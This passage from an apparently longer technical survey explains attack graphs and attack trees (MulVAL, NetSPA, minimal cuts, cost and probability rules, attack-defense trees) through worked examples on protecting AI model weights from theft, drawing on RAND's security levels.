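*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), which presents a tool from Princeton University, uses the monotonic approach but describes the network in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules. A scanner on each machine supplies facts about that machine's software and known flaws, and a public database adds what each flaw lets an attacker do. A firewall tool can supply the permitted connections. Administrators enter by hand who has which accounts, where the important data is, and who may access it. The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly announced flaw can usually be added as a fact without changing the rules.

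The following example illustrates the reasoning on an invented network with a generic weight server. The notation is a simplified version of MulVAL's, and words that start with a capital letter stand for any machine, user or program.

```
Rules
R1  canReach(attacker, Host, Port)
      if startsAt(attacker, Origin), open(Origin, Host, Port)
R2  controls(attacker, Host, User)
      if canReach(attacker, Host, Port),
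         runs(Host, Program, Port, User), flaw(Host, Program)
R3  canReach(attacker, Host2, Port)
      if controls(attacker, Host1, User), open(Host1, Host2, Port)
R4  canRead(attacker, Data)
      if controls(attacker, Host, User), owns(User, Host, Data)

Facts
startsAt(attacker, internet)
open(internet, gateway, p1)
runs(gateway, frontend, p1, webUser)
flaw(gateway, frontend)
open(gateway, weightServer, p2)
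runs(weightServer, loader, p2, storeUser)
flaw(weightServer, loader)
owns(storeUser, weightServer, weights)
```

Here "flaw" means one that lets someone run their own code from another machine. MulVAL would derive the attacker's privileges as follows:

1. By R1, the attacker can reach the gateway, because the firewall lets the internet connect to it.
2. By R2, the attacker controls the gateway as webUser, because the program that answers there has a flaw.
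3. By R3, the attacker can reach the weight server, because the gateway may connect to it.
4. By R2 again, the attacker controls the weight server as storeUser, because its loader has a flaw too.
5. By R4, the attacker can read the weights, because storeUser owns the files.

MulVAL then compares this result with the lab's policy. If the policy lets only certain engineers read the weights, step 5 is a violation, and the tool prints the chain that led to it. Removing the connection from the gateway to the weight server would eliminate steps 3 to 5. But a lab that sells access to its model needs some such connection, so it may have to fix one of the programs instead.

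Each node in MulVAL's graph is a single logical statement, so the graph shows why an attack is possible, whereas a state graph shows how it unfolds (Saha, *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, 2008). Saha extended MulVAL to explain conditions that contain "not", as when a later step works only if an earlier exploit has not crashed the service.

Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a policy violation, and the administrators patched it. Only someone who already had an account could exploit the other three. The administrators trusted their users, so they left these unpatched and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. A graph can save work in this way, but at an AI lab the same reasoning would leave open three flaws that a disgruntled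 employee could use, unless the analyst also ran the model with an insider as the attacker.

MulVAL could analyze 84% of the flaws in its test collection for Red Hat Linux, namely those that give an attacker more privileges or shut down a service. It had no rules for flaws that only leak information, because the vulnerability database did not specify which information would leak. This omission matters for weight theft because a thief can take the weights without controlling the server if a flaw lets them read the files.

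### Running times and network sizes

Ou and colleagues timed the reasoning on artificial networks of web servers, file servers and workstations, using an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

| Hosts | Reasoning time (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 |
| 2,000 | 15.8 |

Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 hosts roughly quadrupled the analysis time, which is much slower growth than the exponential growth of a state graph. The real network took 0.08 seconds to analyze, but the analysis grouped similar machines and so treated the network as three hosts.

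Collecting the facts took much longer than reasoning about them. Scanning a single machine took 236 seconds. Ou and colleagues also ran the scanner in parallel on 33 machines around the world. After 10 minutes, 25 machines had responded, and 29 had responded by the time they ended the trial at 15 minutes.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed NetSPA for larger networks, with the goal of analyzing thousands of hosts in minutes on inexpensive hardware. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) reports field trials on networks of up to 3,400 hosts and simulations with more than 40,000. In the field trials, NetSPA identified a small number of "stepping-stone" hosts that administrators needed to patch to block outside attackers.

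NetSPA reached these sizes by leaving repeated steps out of its graphs. An attacker could take over 10 hosts in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so a graph that shows every order has more than three million nodes. The simplest alternative shows each host once, with one route to it. Given which hosts can connect, the work of building this graph grows at most with the square of the number of hosts. But if an administrator patches a flaw on that route, the graph can't show whether another route exists. Lippmann and colleagues designed a "predictive" graph, which drops repeated steps but keeps enough alternatives to show the effect of a patch correctly. On a network without internal firewalls, the work of building it grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of hosts, but firewalls can greatly increase that work.

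NetSPA also simplifies the attacker by assuming that they will exploit any flaw they can reach, regardless of skill or cost. Lippmann and colleagues defend this assumption with figures from 2004, when about 70% of newly announced flaws were easy to exploit. When a flaw required attack code, that code was published an average of six days after the announcement. The assumption is reasonable when planning against a state, but it loses the distinction between OC2 and OC4 attackers that Phillips and Swiler's attacker profile would have kept.

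NetSPA's overall score can understate the theft of model weights. The administrator gives each host a value, and the score is the percentage of total value that the attacker captures. Suppose a network has 999 ordinary machines worth 100 each and a weight server worth 5,000, the values that the report suggests for desktops and an important file server. An attacker who takes only the weight server then scores under 5%, even though that server was the target. A lab would have to give it a far higher value or assess it separately.

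### What the data leaves out

A scanner detects only published flaws, so a graph built from its results omits unknown ones. MulVAL partly addresses this by letting the analyst assume a flaw in each program in turn and check whether the security policy still holds. On 1,000 hosts with 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds for one assumed flaw at a time and 273 seconds for every pair. The test shows which programs the lab's security depends on, but not which of them have unknown flaws.

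Scanners also make mistakes about known flaws. Lippmann and colleagues found that their scanner sometimes reported a flaw based on the version number alone, even though the administrator might already have patched it. Sommestad and Sandström later tested how useful MulVAL is when run on scanner output.

These attack graphs mostly leave out people. NetSPA excludes social engineering and did not yet cover attacks that begin when a user opens a malicious page. Sheyner and Wing include such an attack, but their model assumes that the attacker can persuade someone to visit the page. The graphs also leave out suppliers, because if a supplier ships a tampered update, a scan for known flaws will report an up-to-date program with nothing wrong, and no edge will be added to the graph.

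NetSPA also leaves out physical attacks. This was a choice, because Phillips and Swiler's attacker profile had already included physical access. An analyst could add physical access to MulVAL by hand as another fact and rule.

Most of the reference tree would therefore need information from other sources. MulVAL can include a second copy of the weights only if an administrator has entered its location. Extending a staff account's permissions depends more on access rules than on software flaws, and graphs of permissions came later. A firewall rule shows that one machine may connect to another, but not whether anyone would notice two terabytes of data being moved out over that connection.

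## Choosing controls by minimal cuts, from 2002

A lab that knows every route to its weights still has to choose which steps to block. Blocking every step would be expensive and unnecessary, because an attack fails if the lab blocks even one step it needs. A minimal cut is a set of steps chosen so that blocking all of them stops every modeled attack, but leaving any one unblocked lets some attack through.

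### Two meanings of "cut"

Fault-tree texts use "minimal cut set" to mean the opposite of a minimal cut. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for querying fault trees, defines it as a minimal set of events that together cause the top event. In an attack tree, this is a minimal attack. The fault-tree term for a minimal cut is "minimal path set", a minimal set of events whose absence keeps the system working.

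| Minimal set that ... | Attack trees | Fault trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brings about the top event | Minimal attack | Minimal cut set |
| prevents it if blocked | Minimal cut | Minimal path set |

The example tree in *BFL* has two minimal cut sets, {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}. Preventing one event from each set keeps the system working, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 minimal path sets: {IW, IT}, {IW, H2}, {H3, IT} and {H3, H2}.

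The same rule holds for attacks. A cut must contain at least one leaf of every minimal attack, since otherwise the attacker could carry out the one it misses. This is also enough. *How hard can it be?* (2024), a paper on measuring attack campaigns with attack trees, points out that the minimal attacks determine all the successful ones. Any successful attack includes a minimal attack, and therefore a blocked step.

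### The cuts of the reference tree

The reference tree has three minimal attacks: {a, b, e}, {a, d, e} and {c, e}. All three include e, the transfer of the data out, so {e} is a cut. A cut without e must include c to stop the insider. It must also stop both account routes, either by blocking a, the staff account they share, or by blocking both b and d. The minimal cuts are therefore {e}, {a, c} and {b, c, d}.

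There is also a mechanical method, which *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses to find path sets. The analyst swaps every AND with an OR and reads off the minimal attacks of the swapped tree, known as its dual. For the reference tree, the swap gives

e ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ (b ∧ d)))

and the same three sets.

To choose between them, the lab needs to know the cost of each control. Suppose that blocking step a costs the lab 6, b 3, c 5, d 1 and e 10. These figures are invented, like the attacker's costs.

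| Minimal cut | What the lab blocks | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {e} | Moving the data out | 10 |
| {a, c} | Account takeover and the insider | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| {b, c, d} | Extended permissions, the insider and the second copy | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The cut with the fewest controls, {e}, is not the cheapest, but the margin is thin. If controls on insiders cost 7 instead of 5, {b, c, d} would cost 11 and {e} would be the cheapest. A team with rough estimates should treat these two cuts as tied and choose on other grounds, such as which would still work if the tree contained a mistake.

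A lab that can't afford a cut can still make theft more expensive. *SPEAR* (2025), which finds attacks with AI planning software, looks for changes that either leave the attacker with no route to the goal or raise the cost of the cheapest route, and lets the defender compare them. In the reference tree, blocking d costs the lab 1 and raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $350,000 to $550,000. Blocking b as well raises the lab's total cost to 4 and leaves only the insider route, which OC3 hackers can't afford. The two controls would not stop an employee who can already read the weights.

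### Why the smallest cut is hard to find

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) studied how to choose controls using graphs produced by a model checker. Each edge is labeled with an attack step. They call a set of steps critical if every path from the start to the intruder's goal uses at least one of them, so a critical set with no unnecessary steps is a minimal cut. In their example, an outsider with four kinds of attack step wants administrator rights on a database machine. Three of these steps are each necessary, so removing any one of them protects the machine. The fourth only helps the outsider avoid detection.

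A program can quickly check a proposed set of controls by deleting the edges they block and testing whether the goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Jha and colleagues showed that the problem is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection, where each set is an attack.

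Even listing the attacks may be impractical. Jha and colleagues give a graph in which the intruder can take or skip each of n steps in turn. The graph grows in proportion to n, but it represents 2ⁿ sets of steps, which is more than a million when n is 20.

#### When the problem is easy

Standard algorithms can quickly find the cheapest set of edges to block when any path from start to goal is a complete attack and the defender pays for each edge separately. The problem is then an ordinary minimum cut. The algorithms treat each edge as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of blocking it. The largest flow the pipes can carry from start to goal equals the cost of the cheapest cut.

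The reference tree can be redrawn in this way, because the version e ∧ (c ∨ (a ∧ (b ∨ d))) uses each leaf only once:

```
start   ──a (6)──>  account
account ──b (3)──>  copy
account ──d (1)──>  copy
start   ──c (5)──>  copy
copy    ──e (10)──> outside
```

Pipe a can carry 6, but b and d together can carry only 4 of that onwards. Pipe c adds 5, so 9 reaches e, which can carry 10. Pipes b, c and d are full, and they form the minimum cut.

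In a tree where no leaf repeats, AND nodes cause no difficulty either. The defender has to block every child of an OR node, so those costs are added, but only the cheapest child of an AND node. This is the reverse of the attacker's calculation. It can give the wrong answer when routes share a step. In the original drawing of the reference tree, a appears twice, and working up the tree still gives 9. But if blocking a cost 3.5, the same calculation would again give 9, although {a, c} would cost only 8.5. The error arises because the calculation treats each route separately, when one control on a would stop both.

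In a large graph, the same account or flaw may appear in thousands of routes, and redrawing the graph will not reduce it to a single edge. The problem is hard for the same reason in the graphs used by Jha and colleagues, which have no AND nodes but repeat the same attack step on many edges.

#### Good cuts without a perfect search

Jha and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that blocks the step that appears in the most remaining attacks, removes those attacks, and repeats until none are left. The resulting cut can be larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d, where d is the largest number of attacks that share a step. This limit is at most 1.83 for the reference tree, which has three attacks, and about 5.2 when d is 100. Counting the attacks that contain each step is fast if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same step twice.

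The greedy rule finds {e} at once because e appears in all three attacks. A common variant accounts for cost by picking the step with the lowest cost per attack blocked. It blocks d first (1 for one attack), then b (3 for one), then c (5 for one), and reaches the cheapest cut at 9. But if blocking e cost 8, the variant would still choose d, b and c for 9, even though {e} alone would block all three attacks for 8.

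Another approach avoids listing the attacks in advance. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) use it in *Trust a Few* to find which assumptions, such as a key staying secret, a security protocol needs. Their program picks a set of assumptions and runs a checker to find an attack that still works. It records which assumptions would have stopped that attack and uses the record to pick the next set. Mittal and Thakkar prove that the minimal sufficient sets of assumptions are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal attacks, so these sets correspond to minimal cuts.

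A version with costs works on the reference tree:

1. With no controls, the checker reports the cheapest attack, {a, d, e}. The cheapest way to stop it is to block d, for 1.
2. The checker reports {a, b, e}. The cheapest way to stop both is to block b and d, for 4.
3. The checker reports {c, e}. The cheapest way to stop all three is to block b, c and d, for 9.
4. The checker finds no attack, so {b, c, d} is the cheapest cut.

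The cut is optimal because every cheaper set fails to stop at least one of the reported attacks. Mittal and Thakkar tested their loop on artificial problems with up to 80 candidate assumptions. In every run that finished, it needed only one query for each minimal attack and one for each minimal set of assumptions, provided the checker reported only minimal attacks. Trying every combination of 80 assumptions could take about 10²⁴ queries. The problem is still hard in the worst case, because the number of minimal attacks can be enormous and each proposal requires solving a hitting set problem.

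### Changes that remove several steps

So far each control has blocked one step. In practice, administrators block a step such as "gets a user account on host 1" indirectly, by closing a port, patching a program or switching off a service, and each of these changes may affect several steps.

*Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* (Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, 2007) uses monotonic graphs that link exploits to the conditions they need or produce, such as a connection between two machines. Wang and colleagues say that a defender can't remove every exploit, because the graphs also include normal services that attackers can misuse.

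In their example, an attacker on host 0 wants administrator rights on host 2. The attacker can get a user account on host 2 through its file-transfer service, either directly or by way of host 1. Host 1 has two weak points of its own, a file-transfer service and a login service. On host 2, one more flaw raises the user account to administrator. Suppose that this last flaw has no patch. The administrator can then make host 2 safe in two minimal ways:

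- block file transfer to host 2 from both host 0 and host 1; or
- block file transfer from host 0 to both other hosts, and the login service from host 0 to host 1.

Noel, Jajodia and their colleagues used this kind of reasoning to develop a method for hardening networks. They expressed the safety of the goal as a Boolean formula over the initial conditions, the facts that hold before the attack begins, and looked for the cheapest way to satisfy it. Administrators control initial conditions directly, whereas blocking one exploit in the middle of the graph may only push the attacker onto another route to the same privilege.

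Assigning a cost to each condition separately can still overstate the total. Switching off file transfer on host 2, for example, is a single action that removes both connections in the first option. Later work by Albanese, Jajodia and Noel therefore assigned costs to actions, each of which can remove several conditions. Finding the lowest-cost set of actions is also intractable, so they designed an approximation that gives near-optimal results and, for some settings, runs in time almost proportional to the size of the graph. The cost of an action should include the work it disrupts, since switching off file transfer also affects the people who use it.

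This was still a standard way to frame the problem in 2026. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) concerns Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Its literature review describes hardening as using a limited budget to reduce what an attacker can reach, and calls such problems often intractable. Some methods rank the vulnerabilities and let administrators choose which to fix.

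For weights, one such action could replace a whole cut. At its third security level and above, RAND wants even authorized users to work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. If no user can read the files directly, extending an account's permissions gains the attacker little, and ordinary researchers can't hand the weights over. The rule also covers second copies. This one measure would therefore weaken b, c and d together. If it cost 7, it would be cheaper than any of the three cuts in the table. A lab that first chose the smallest set of steps, {e}, and only then looked for measures would miss this one.

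Changing existing workflows might cost much more than the software. RAND notes that many of them, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, need full access to the weights. The measure also leaves part of c in place, because somebody has to be able to copy a model to a new data center. RAND would limit that ability to 20 people and require several people to approve each copy.

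### When the tree lacks a path

A cut is guaranteed to stop only the modeled attacks. The reference tree includes no supplier and no way to carry data out by hand, and each omission affects the cuts differently.

Suppose a supplier already has read access to the weights (f), perhaps to maintain the storage. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, still has to move the data out, so the new minimal attack is {f, e}. The cut {e} still works, but {a, c} and {b, c, d} fail because neither contains f or e. They protect the lab's own accounts, staff and spare copies, none of which this attacker needs.

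Suppose instead that an insider who can read the weights can carry storage media out of the building (h). The new minimal attack is {c, h}. It avoids the network, so the cut {e} does not stop it. The other two cuts still work because both block c.

| Cut | Cost | If {f, e} exists | If {c, h} exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {e} | 10 | Holds | Fails unless the lab also blocks c or h |
| {a, c} | 11 | Fails unless the lab also blocks f or e | Holds |
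| {b, c, d} | 9 | Fails unless the lab also blocks f or e | Holds |

The cheapest cut on the original tree therefore does not stop the supplier, and the cut with the fewest controls does not stop the insider with a disk. Neither weakness shows up in the costs. A team can look for such gaps by asking, for each cut, how someone could steal the weights without using any step in it. For {e}, the team would ask how weights could leave other than through the monitored network, and for {b, c, d}, who or what else can read a copy. These questions are narrower than asking what is missing from the tree, and people who run the buildings or manage the supplier contracts can answer them.

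RAND has a measure for each of these gaps. Its third level denies outside services access to the weights, which blocks f, and its fourth bans digital devices in or near the rooms that hold the weights, which makes h much harder. RAND also warns that extra spending against one category of attack, such as running unauthorized code, doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as physical access or bribery. In the table, for example, spending more on blocking a, b and d does nothing to stop {f, e}.

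### Layers and shared failures

Blocking b, c, d and e costs 19, about twice as much as the cheapest cut, but every attack in the original tree then includes at least two blocked steps. These controls also stop {f, e} by blocking e, and {c, h} by blocking c. They would not stop a supplier's technician who carries a disk out, {f, h}.

Two cuts back each other up only if they have no step in common. The cuts {a, c} and {b, c, d} both depend on c, so both fail if the controls on insiders fail.

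RAND similarly requires two independent security layers at its third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Each layer should remain secure even if attackers completely undermine all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system's security. In an attack tree, this means that every layer must be a cut by itself and no two layers may share a step.

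Each layer has to block a different step of every attack, so there can't be more layers than steps in the shortest attack. In the reference tree that attack is {c, e}, which allows two layers. To reach four, the lab would have to make attacks take more steps. For example, it could put separate software and hardware limits on the data leaving the system, so that the attacker has to defeat both. Leaf e would then become an AND node with two leaves.

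Controls on separate leaves can fail together. The lab might enforce its rules on permissions, insider access and second copies through one account-management system. An attacker who takes over that system can undo the controls on b, c and d. If the system's administrators can also change the second layer, the limit on outgoing data, then one compromised administrator is enough to unblock all four steps.

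If two layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail together 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker gains control of an administrator who can switch off both, the chance that both fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Strengthening the layers can't bring it below 5%.

Some of RAND's requirements address these shared failures. At the third level, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the approval. At the fourth, RAND wants hardware, not software alone, to enforce key limits at critical points, so that a stolen administrator account can't remove them. The lab should also add to its tree the compromise of the systems that manage its controls, as a step that reopens the steps those controls block. The checker would then report the attack through the administrator, and the cut would have to block it.

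Real controls rarely block a step completely. Staff training stops some account takeovers, and background checks catch some recruited insiders. A cut made of such controls lowers the attacker's chance of success, but not to zero, so the lab also needs to estimate the size of the reduction.

### Centralized copies and output limits

Centralizing the weights mainly blocks d. RAND's second level keeps weights on servers and off laptops. Researchers may still make untracked copies, so the lab has to search for any that break the rules. At the third level, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places and staff can't create another copy by themselves.

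Blocking d matters more when some copies of the weights are kept outside the protected network. In the reference tree, it costs 1, appears in only one minimal cut, and by itself leaves two attacks open, but the tree assumes that every copy leaves through the same exit, e. If a researcher's copy sits on an outside server, moving it out is a different step, e₂, and the second minimal attack becomes {a, d, e₂}. Blocking e doesn't stop that attack, so a lab that relies on its output limit must also block d, for a total cost of 11, or stop the attack some other way. This is a concrete reason for RAND's view that centralizing copies is a prerequisite for many other protections.

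The hardware limit on output rate, which RAND introduces at its fourth level, comes closest to the cut {e}. It applies to all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker reached the weights. It slows the transfer so much that a full copy would take years. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the lab also needs the ban on devices.

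The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. A lab that agrees with the second group would have to set the cost of blocking e far above 10. The cheapest cut would then still be {b, c, d}, and the lab's most urgent gap would still be the supplier's access.

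## Attack-defense trees and the calculation of cost, skill and probability, from 2005

To estimate how much an imperfect control hinders the whole theft, an analyst has to combine values from the leaves of the tree up to the root. Schneier described this method but didn't say which kinds of value it works correctly for. Mauw and Oostdijk worked out the conditions for a correct result in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (presented at a conference in 2005 and published in 2006).

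### One rule for AND and one for OR

Mauw and Oostdijk formalized the idea that a tree represents a set of attacks, whatever the tree's shape. An analyst can redraw a tree without changing its attacks by merging an AND node into the AND node above it, or by splitting an AND node that contains alternatives into one AND node for each alternative. Repeating these steps turns any tree into a list of attacks. For the reference tree, the list is {a, b, e}, {a, d, e} and {c, e}.

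An attribute then needs a set of possible values, one rule for AND nodes and one for OR nodes. Working up the tree should give the same result however the analyst drew it, so the rules have to satisfy

x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)

for all values x, y and z. Cost passes this test, because x + min(y, z) is the same as min(x + y, x + z). In the later literature, a pair of rules that passes is called a semiring.

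| Attribute | AND rule | OR rule | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest cost | Sum | Minimum | The attacker pays for each step separately and chooses the cheapest attack |
| Lowest skill | Maximum | Minimum | One scale covers every kind of skill, and whoever can do the hardest step can do the rest |
| Chance of the likeliest attack | Product | Maximum | Steps succeed independently, and the attacker commits to one attack |
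| Chance that any attack succeeds | Product | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | The attacker attempts every step, steps succeed independently, and no leaf appears twice |

The skill rule can favor a different attack from the cost rule. If the skill levels for a to e are 4, 7, 2, 5 and 3 on an invented scale of 1 to 10, the account routes need skill 7 with extended permissions and 5 with the second copy. Recruiting an insider, the most expensive attack, needs only 3. But using a single scale is questionable, because persuading an employee and extending an account's permissions take quite different talents.

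Mauw and Oostdijk also give an attribute that fails the test, the cost of defending against every attack. It takes the minimum at AND nodes and the sum at OR nodes. These rules gave the cost of 9 for the minimal cut when blocking *a* cost 3.5, although a cut costing 8.5 existed.

### When a leaf appears twice

Suppose that steps a to e succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, again invented. The likeliest single attack is {a, d, e}, at 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. An attacker who attempts every step has a better chance, since one route may work where another fails. Working up the original drawing of the tree gives:

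1. The two account routes reach a readable copy with probabilities 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the insider with 0.1.
2. At least one of the three works with probability 1 − 0.82 × 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.439.
3. Moving the data out works half the time, so the root gets 0.220.

The correct figure is 0.174. The calculation counts the account takeover (a) twice, as though an attacker who failed at it on one route could still succeed at it on the other, when one failure rules out both routes. The redrawn tree e ∧ (c ∨ (a ∧ (b ∨ d))), in which a appears once, gives the correct figure. The two trees describe the same attacks but get different values because the "any attack" rules fail Mauw and Oostdijk's test.

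Even the probability of 0.174 applies to an unusual attacker, one who attempts all five steps. Doing so costs $1.55 million, more than any one of the three attacks, and gives the lab five chances to notice.

The cost calculation was free of this error in the reference tree because the OR node takes only one account route, so the total includes the cost of *a* once. The error would occur if the repeated leaf were on both sides of an AND node. For example, if moving the data out also required the staff account, working up the tree would count the account's cost twice and give 400 instead of 350 for the cheapest attack.

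A shared leaf doesn't distort the skill calculation in either position, because the maximum of 4 and 4 is still 4. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) proved more generally that shared leaves cause no error if combining a value with itself under the AND rule or the OR rule leaves it unchanged, and if adding a needless step never gives the attacker a better value.

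Counting a leaf twice is sometimes right. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. One "open door" is enough to work out whether the attack is possible, but all three count towards how long it takes. For this reason, Mauw and Oostdijk let a step occur several times in one attack. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a repeated label means one action or several. Taking over one staff account for two purposes is one action, but taking over two accounts because the lab requires two approvals is two actions.

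### Decision diagrams

One general remedy for shared leaves is a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about which steps succeed. Every route through the diagram asks about a leaf at most once, so no leaf can count twice. For the reference tree, one such diagram is:

```
e succeeds?   no: theft fails      yes: ask c
c succeeds?   yes: theft succeeds  no: ask a
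a succeeds?   no: theft fails      yes: ask b
b succeeds?   yes: theft succeeds  no: ask d
d succeeds?   yes: theft succeeds  no: theft fails
```

The analyst works backward from the last question. To calculate probability, the analyst gives each question the average of the values of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. To calculate cost, the analyst gives each question the lower of the cost of skipping the step and the cost of taking it.

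| Question | Chance of success from here | Lowest cost from here ($ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | 0.8 | 100 |
| b | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 | min(300, 100) = 100 |
| a | 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276 | 50 + 100 = 150 |
| c | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.276 = 0.348 | min(900, 150) = 150 |
| e | 0.5 × 0.348 = 0.174 | 200 + 150 = 350 |

Fault-tree analysts already used binary decision diagrams to calculate the probability of failure. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extended the method to most of the common attack-tree attributes, and to finding the several cheapest attacks instead of one. They also proved that calculating these attributes is NP-hard in general when leaves are shared. The method's running time is proportional to the size of the diagram, which can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. The size depends heavily on the order in which the diagram tests the leaves, and finding the best order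 is also NP-hard.

In practice the diagrams are often compact, and an analyst can shrink them further by separately calculating the value of any subtree that shares nothing with the rest of the tree, then treating that subtree as a single leaf. In a tree for weight theft, the subtree for physical theft of a disk might qualify, but those for cloud storage and internal tools probably wouldn't, since both depend on the same staff accounts. As of 2022, no efficient general method existed for trees with both shared leaves and steps in a required order.

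### Adding the defender's moves

An ordinary attack tree shows only what the attacker does. In the attack-defense trees of Kordy and colleagues, every node belongs to either the attacker or the defender. Each node can have children of its own side, which break it down through AND or OR, and one child of the other side, which counters it and can be countered in turn. In their example of a data center, attackers guess passwords from a dictionary, so the company requires strong ones. Staff then write these on notes or reuse them elsewhere, which gives the attackers a new way in.

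Kordy and colleagues call the side that owns the root the proponent and the other side the opponent. For weight theft the proponent is the attacker, and the rules for the attacker's lowest cost depend on who owns each node:

| Node | If the attacker owns it | If the defender owns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OR | Minimum | Sum |
| AND | Sum | Minimum |
| Node with a counter | Sum | Minimum |

The rules reverse at the defender's nodes because the attacker wants those nodes to fail. If any one of several defenses could stop the attack, the attacker has to defeat them all, and the cost is the sum of defeating each one. If a defense needs all its parts, the attacker defeats whichever part is cheapest to defeat. A defense the attacker cannot defeat has an infinite cost.

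The first defense we add to the reference tree is a physical security key, which the lab requires for every staff login (K). An attacker can respond by hijacking a session after an employee has logged in (s), at an invented cost of 250.

```
a. Compromise a staff account                   50
└── countered by K. Physical key at login        ∞
    └── countered by s. Hijack a live session  250
```

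The defense now costs the attacker min(∞, 250) = 250 to defeat, so leaf a effectively costs 50 + 250 = 300. The three attacks change as follows:

| Attack | No defense | With K, no answer to it | With K and s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second copy, {a, d, e} | 350 | Blocked | 600 |
| Extended permissions, {a, b, e} | 550 | Blocked | 800 |
| Insider, {c, e} | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

An analyst who stopped at K would conclude that the cheapest theft costs $1.1 million, which is beyond the $1 million budget of OC3 hackers. Adding one counter lowers the cost to $600,000, well within that budget. The analyst has to judge how many rounds to include, and stopping early is riskiest right after a defense, when the tree looks safest.

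### What the defender pays

These calculations include only the attacker's costs. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) adds a separate set of costs for the defender. The defender chooses first, and the attacker sees the defenses and picks the cheapest attack that still works. The result is a Pareto front, a list of the sets of defenses that no other set beats. One set beats another if it costs the defender no more and the attacker no less, and is strictly better for the defender on at least one of the two.

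For the reference tree, suppose that the physical keys cost the lab 2, and keep the earlier invented costs for blocking a, b, c, d or e completely (6, 3, 5, 1 and 10). The front has six options:

| Lab spends | Controls | Cheapest remaining attack ($ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 350 |
| 1 | Block d | 550 |
| 2 | Physical keys | 600 |
| 3 | Physical keys, block d | 800 |
| 4 | Block b and d | 1,100 |
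| 9 | Block b, c and d | None |

The physical keys are the best use of a budget of 2, but the best use of a budget of 4 does not include them. A lab that buys the keys first and later decides to make the attack too expensive for OC3 hackers will spend 6 in total instead of 4. It should therefore decide which attackers it wants to deter before it buys anything.

Copae and colleagues use decision diagrams for trees with shared leaves. The diagrams put all the questions about defenses before those about attacks, because the attacker responds to what the defender has built. The researchers tested their methods on randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes. The front can double in length with each added defense, although it is usually much shorter than this worst case. The defender in their model makes all its choices in advance, so the model doesn't cover a lab that notices an intrusion and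 reacts.

### Cost against stealth

Attackers also care about being caught. Suppose that the chances of carrying out steps a to e without detection are 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and that detection at any step ends the theft. If the chances are independent, they multiply along an attack:

| Attack | Cost ($ thousand) | Chance of escaping detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, d, e} | 350 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 |
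| {a, b, e} | 550 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 |
| {c, e} | 1,100 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 |

Extending an account's permissions is more expensive and easier to detect than finding a second copy, so no attacker who cares only about cost and stealth would choose it. Neither of the other two attacks dominates the other, so together they form the attacker's Pareto front. A program that keeps all the undominated pairs of values at each node, instead of a single number, can find the front without listing every attack.

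The choice between the two depends on how much the attacker would lose by being caught. If that loss is L, in thousands of dollars, the expected total is 350 + 0.595L for the second copy and 1,100 + 0.525L for the insider. These are equal when L is about 10,700, or $10.7 million. A criminal group that would move on to another target if caught would choose the second copy, while an intelligence service that values that loss at more than $10.7 million would recruit the insider.

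That threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the chance of recruiting an insider undetected were 0.8 instead of 0.95, the insider attack would have a stealth of 0.40 and be worse on both measures. The single value of 0.5 for e is also crude, because the chance of detection depends on how long the transfer takes.

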